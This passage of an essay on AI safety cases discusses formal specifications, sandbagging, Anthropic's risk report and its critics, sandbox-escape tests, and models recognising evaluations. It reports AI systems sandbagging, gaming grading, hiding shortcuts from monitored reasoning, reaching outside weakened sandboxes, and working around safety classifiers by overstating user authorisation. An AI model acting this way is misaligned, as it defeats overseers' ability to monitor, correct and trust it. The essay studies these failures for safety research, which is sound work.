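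*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong. Someone asks a model to write in formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The model wrote the statement with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from a condition that is never true, so the checker could accept a proof of the false claim.

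The same thing can happen with a sandbox. "If the agent is in restricted mode, it sends no data" is true of any system whose restricted mode never switches on. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might believe the system was secure.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to say that specifications need experts, but their figures come from other researchers. In one benchmark, leading models wrote specifications of real systems that scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to describe etcd, a database that many cloud services use, Claude essentially returned the specification from a paper on etcd's underlying algorithm. In another study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Models that judged specifications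 for code missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

For most of the software around an agent, then, stating the right property is now a bigger obstacle than proving it. Proofs can still be hard to find. Claude couldn't prove some of its targets, and nobody has verified a kernel anywhere near the size of Linux, but those limits are moving quickly. A wrong specification is also harder to notice than a failed proof, because it can pass every check. The projects that went best began with a statement that people had already settled, such as Fermat's equation, a published compression standard, or a test that the program doesn't crash. Nobody has such a statement for "don't harm the user", and being able to write longer proofs won't provide one.

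People can still write some specifications well if they put their effort into them. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft in which a team reviews and signs off a specification of what the software should do, an agent writes the code, and a proof checker confirms that the code complies. The team has far less to read than if it reviewed the code. The specification then needs protection, because an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. A builder can keep that statement in a file the agent can't change and check the finished proof against it.

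## Honesty, effort and intent: properties that are tested for

A specification describes what a program should do, but people also want the model itself to tell the truth, try its best, have no hidden aims and let people correct it. Developers can't express these properties as rules about which actions a boundary should allow, so they test for them and argue from the results that the risk is small. Anthropic publishes such an argument every few months, and its critics have gone through it claim by claim.

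### The same action, good or bad

A coding agent might end its work by writing, "I ran the tests and they all pass." Sending this sentence is the same action whether it is true or false, so a rule that lists permitted actions can't allow the true report and block the false one. In this case, though, the harness carries out the tool calls, so it can run the tests itself and enter the result in a part of the report that the model can't write to, much as ELBA admits only entries that come from DBLP.

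The harness can't check a claim such as "this design will be easy to maintain", because it has no record to compare it with. Honesty also isn't quite the same as truth. A model that misread the test output can write the same false sentence as one that lied about it, and they differ only in what they believed. A model can also mislead with only true statements, for example by listing the tests that passed and omitting those it skipped. Developers therefore measure how often models make false claims. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

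A model can hold back effort without writing anything false. Suppose an agent has to look for security flaws in a program and reports three. It may have found only three, or it may have found ten and left out seven, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither run contains a bad step, so to tell them apart, a monitor would have to compare the run with what the model could have done. As with secrecy, that comparison involves more than one run.

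A harness can enforce a minimum, such as opening every file before reporting. A builder can also plant known flaws to test whether a model reports what it finds. If a model finds all ten planted flaws, can't tell them from real ones, and has a 30% chance of withholding each flaw it finds, it will report all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But a model that hides only one particular real flaw, to keep it from being fixed, will pass. A model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on a test of dangerous knowledge will also look safer than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

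Intent can't be read from the code either. A function that reads network messages may fail to check their length because the model was careless or because it left a way in on purpose, and the code would be identical. A proof that the function has no memory errors rules out such errors in either case. But intent affects where the next flaw will be. Careless mistakes turn up anywhere, so checking a sample of the work gives a fair estimate of the rest, whereas a saboteur would put flaws where nobody checks, so a sample could miss them.

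Builders can enforce part of accepting correction by construction. If a model's training jobs, like its shutdown controls, are out of its reach, staff can retrain it regardless of its preferences. Keeping models away from training is getting harder. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software and generate training data, so a rule that no model may influence another's training would forbid some of its work. Retraining also shows staff only how the model behaves during training. A model could keep its aims by behaving as its trainers wished until they had finished.

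### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is a more general argument, based on Rice's theorem, that no check could settle questions like these. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Never gives a dishonest answer" would be such a property, if someone could define it.

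*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies related reasoning to containment. It supposes that a procedure could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program *T* and input *I*, someone could then write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes, so the procedure would also decide whether *T* finishes on *I*. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the procedure can't exist. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligent system that can run arbitrary programs.

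The proof is sound, but it is about judging every possible program. An engineer only has to judge the one they mean to run, and can refuse whatever they can't prove safe, as a type checker does. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that the question is undecidable for an arbitrary model. But they point out that engineers could assemble a class of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They want developers to build alignment into the architecture this way instead of adding it to a finished model, and to require that the system always stops after finitely many steps.

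A language model already meets the second requirement if its harness caps the number of tokens. Each token takes a limited amount of arithmetic, so every run ends, and in principle someone could check an exactly defined property of the answers by trying every prompt. The obstacle is the size of the search rather than undecidability, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

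Melo and colleagues' proposal is weaker on what "aligned" means. A proof needs an exact definition, which brings back the specification problem, and the property must still hold when operations are combined. Memory safety can do so in a language designed for it, but honesty doesn't, since a report made entirely of true sentences can still mislead. Rice's theorem is a poor reason to give up on proofs about agents, but answering that objection doesn't make it easier to prove that an agent is honest.

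### Anthropic's argument

Without a proof, a developer has to argue from evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its conclusion that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe. As Mowshowitz quotes the definition, misalignment is "a latent property of a specific computation" inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). So defined, it needn't be observable, and a monitor of the kind Schneider studied can act only on an observable violation, so no such monitor could enforce the absence of misalignment.

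Anthropic sorts the risk by type: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz agrees that this is true, but as an accounting identity, and doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

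Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments. If those results hold outside the tests, a model planning sabotage would have to think about it at length, and the systems that read its reasoning would probably detect the plan. The evidence is incomplete, however, because a model that was good at acting covertly might also hide that ability in a test.

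Anthropic considers broad, unknown misalignment very unlikely. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It is less confident about misalignment limited to particular situations. Mowshowitz agrees about broad misalignment but finds the argument about the limited kind weak, because it rests mostly on experience so far. He notes that one such situation could be when the model is confident nobody is testing it.

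In February, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, including Claude's attacks on real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those attacks, and a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

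Neither fault requires a hostile plan, which supports one of Mowshowitz's main objections. The risk report concentrates on deliberate harm through eight pathways, such as planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and sandbagging on safety research. But OpenAI's agents mostly did damage incidentally, while trying to finish their tasks. They corrupted part of the training process, which is close to what a saboteur would have wanted, so ruling out the eight deliberate pathways doesn't rule out an accident with the same result.

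### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Reading a model's reasoning works as a safeguard only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model was not necessarily taking fewer, since the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

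Judging by the reasoning alone, the penalty in this run would have seemed to be working. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the training couldn't distinguish between the two. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer can partly enforce that policy by construction if it builds the training software so that the component that computes rewards receives only the final answer, never the reasoning. That rule is exact, and it would have prevented this accident. Training could still put some pressure on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The rule only preserves the reasoning as evidence, so somebody still has to read it and recognise a shortcut.

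Anthropic has had a similar problem. It disclosed in its August report that grading pressure had reached its models' reasoning, and Mowshowitz writes in his heading for that part that this happened "quite a lot". This matters for Anthropic's first claim, which depends on models being bad at omitting things from what they write.

Google also tested Gemini 4 Argon directly, in situations designed to elicit sabotage of safety monitoring. The model didn't sabotage the monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

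### A sandbox with a deliberate hole

Anthropic built a test of what its models do when a boundary fails. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. The test measures whether the model will leave the sandbox and what it does next, whereas ordinary sandbox testing measures whether it can get out.

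Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, Help Net Security reported results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

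The fall from 39% is large enough to matter, but the gap between the two newest models is too small to mean much. None of these figures is a rate for everyday use, because every scenario contained a temptation. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary task in a thousand contains a similar one. At 3.1%, the agent would then use something it shouldn't have in about 31 of every million tasks. That may be tolerable for a stray configuration file but not for a key to a company's cloud account, which is why Anthropic keeps some credentials outside the sandbox.

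O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried telling the model what the sandbox was and what its rules were, having auto mode check its actions, and giving it tools for viewing and reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. The measures they tested reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would bring a rate of one in three down to about 1%. Builders can add these measures as a second layer of protection with little effort. But the measures only change what the model chooses to do or have another model judge it, so an agent that ignores the rules and gets past the judge can still exploit the weakness in the sandbox.

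Real use can reveal behaviour that tests might miss. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A harness that kept a record of the user's authorisation could have blocked those actions without determining whether the model was lying.

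### Models that suspect a test

All these results depend on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models can now often recognise when they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2's outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

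A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested, if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic tried to measure whether this suspicion changes behavior. An investigator reviewed transcripts from the automated audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had influenced a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

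Cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That leaves readers unable to correct the other results. A worst case is easy to work out. If a model suspects a test in a fraction *s* of scenarios and never misbehaves in those, an observed rate *o* comes entirely from the rest, and its rate when unsuspecting is

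*o* / (1 − *s*)

With *o* at 3.1% and *s* at 43%, this is about 5.4%. If the model suspected a test nine times out of ten, it would be 31%. Both values of *s* are illustrative. The 43% comes from the audit, not the weakened sandbox, and a model that says it is suspicious may behave no differently. But the correction grows quickly as suspicion becomes more common, so a developer can learn less from a low score.

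Better-disguised tests would help for a while. Mowshowitz also worries that developers who know what they will measure are likely to train towards the measurement, even without meaning to. Claude raised the same concern in a review of the August report, which Anthropic requested and published in the report itself.

### Why METR agreed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments and has tended to accept their conclusions while doubting the support for them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared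 since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's own evidence, partly because Anthropic's summary of a small staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded similarly to the August claim about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

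Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

METR's reason for agreeing depends on the models' limited abilities, so it weakens as models improve. METR had already relied partly on limited abilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Opus 4 and 4.1. An argument that a model isn't yet able to deceive its overseers has to be made again for every release, whereas a sandbox that withholds a credential also protects it from a stronger model, unless that model finds a flaw. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos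 5.2* (2026) that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but described the company's method for its main risk categories as collecting a lot of data and then going by feel. Meanwhile, the abilities that METR's judgement depends on keep growing. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.
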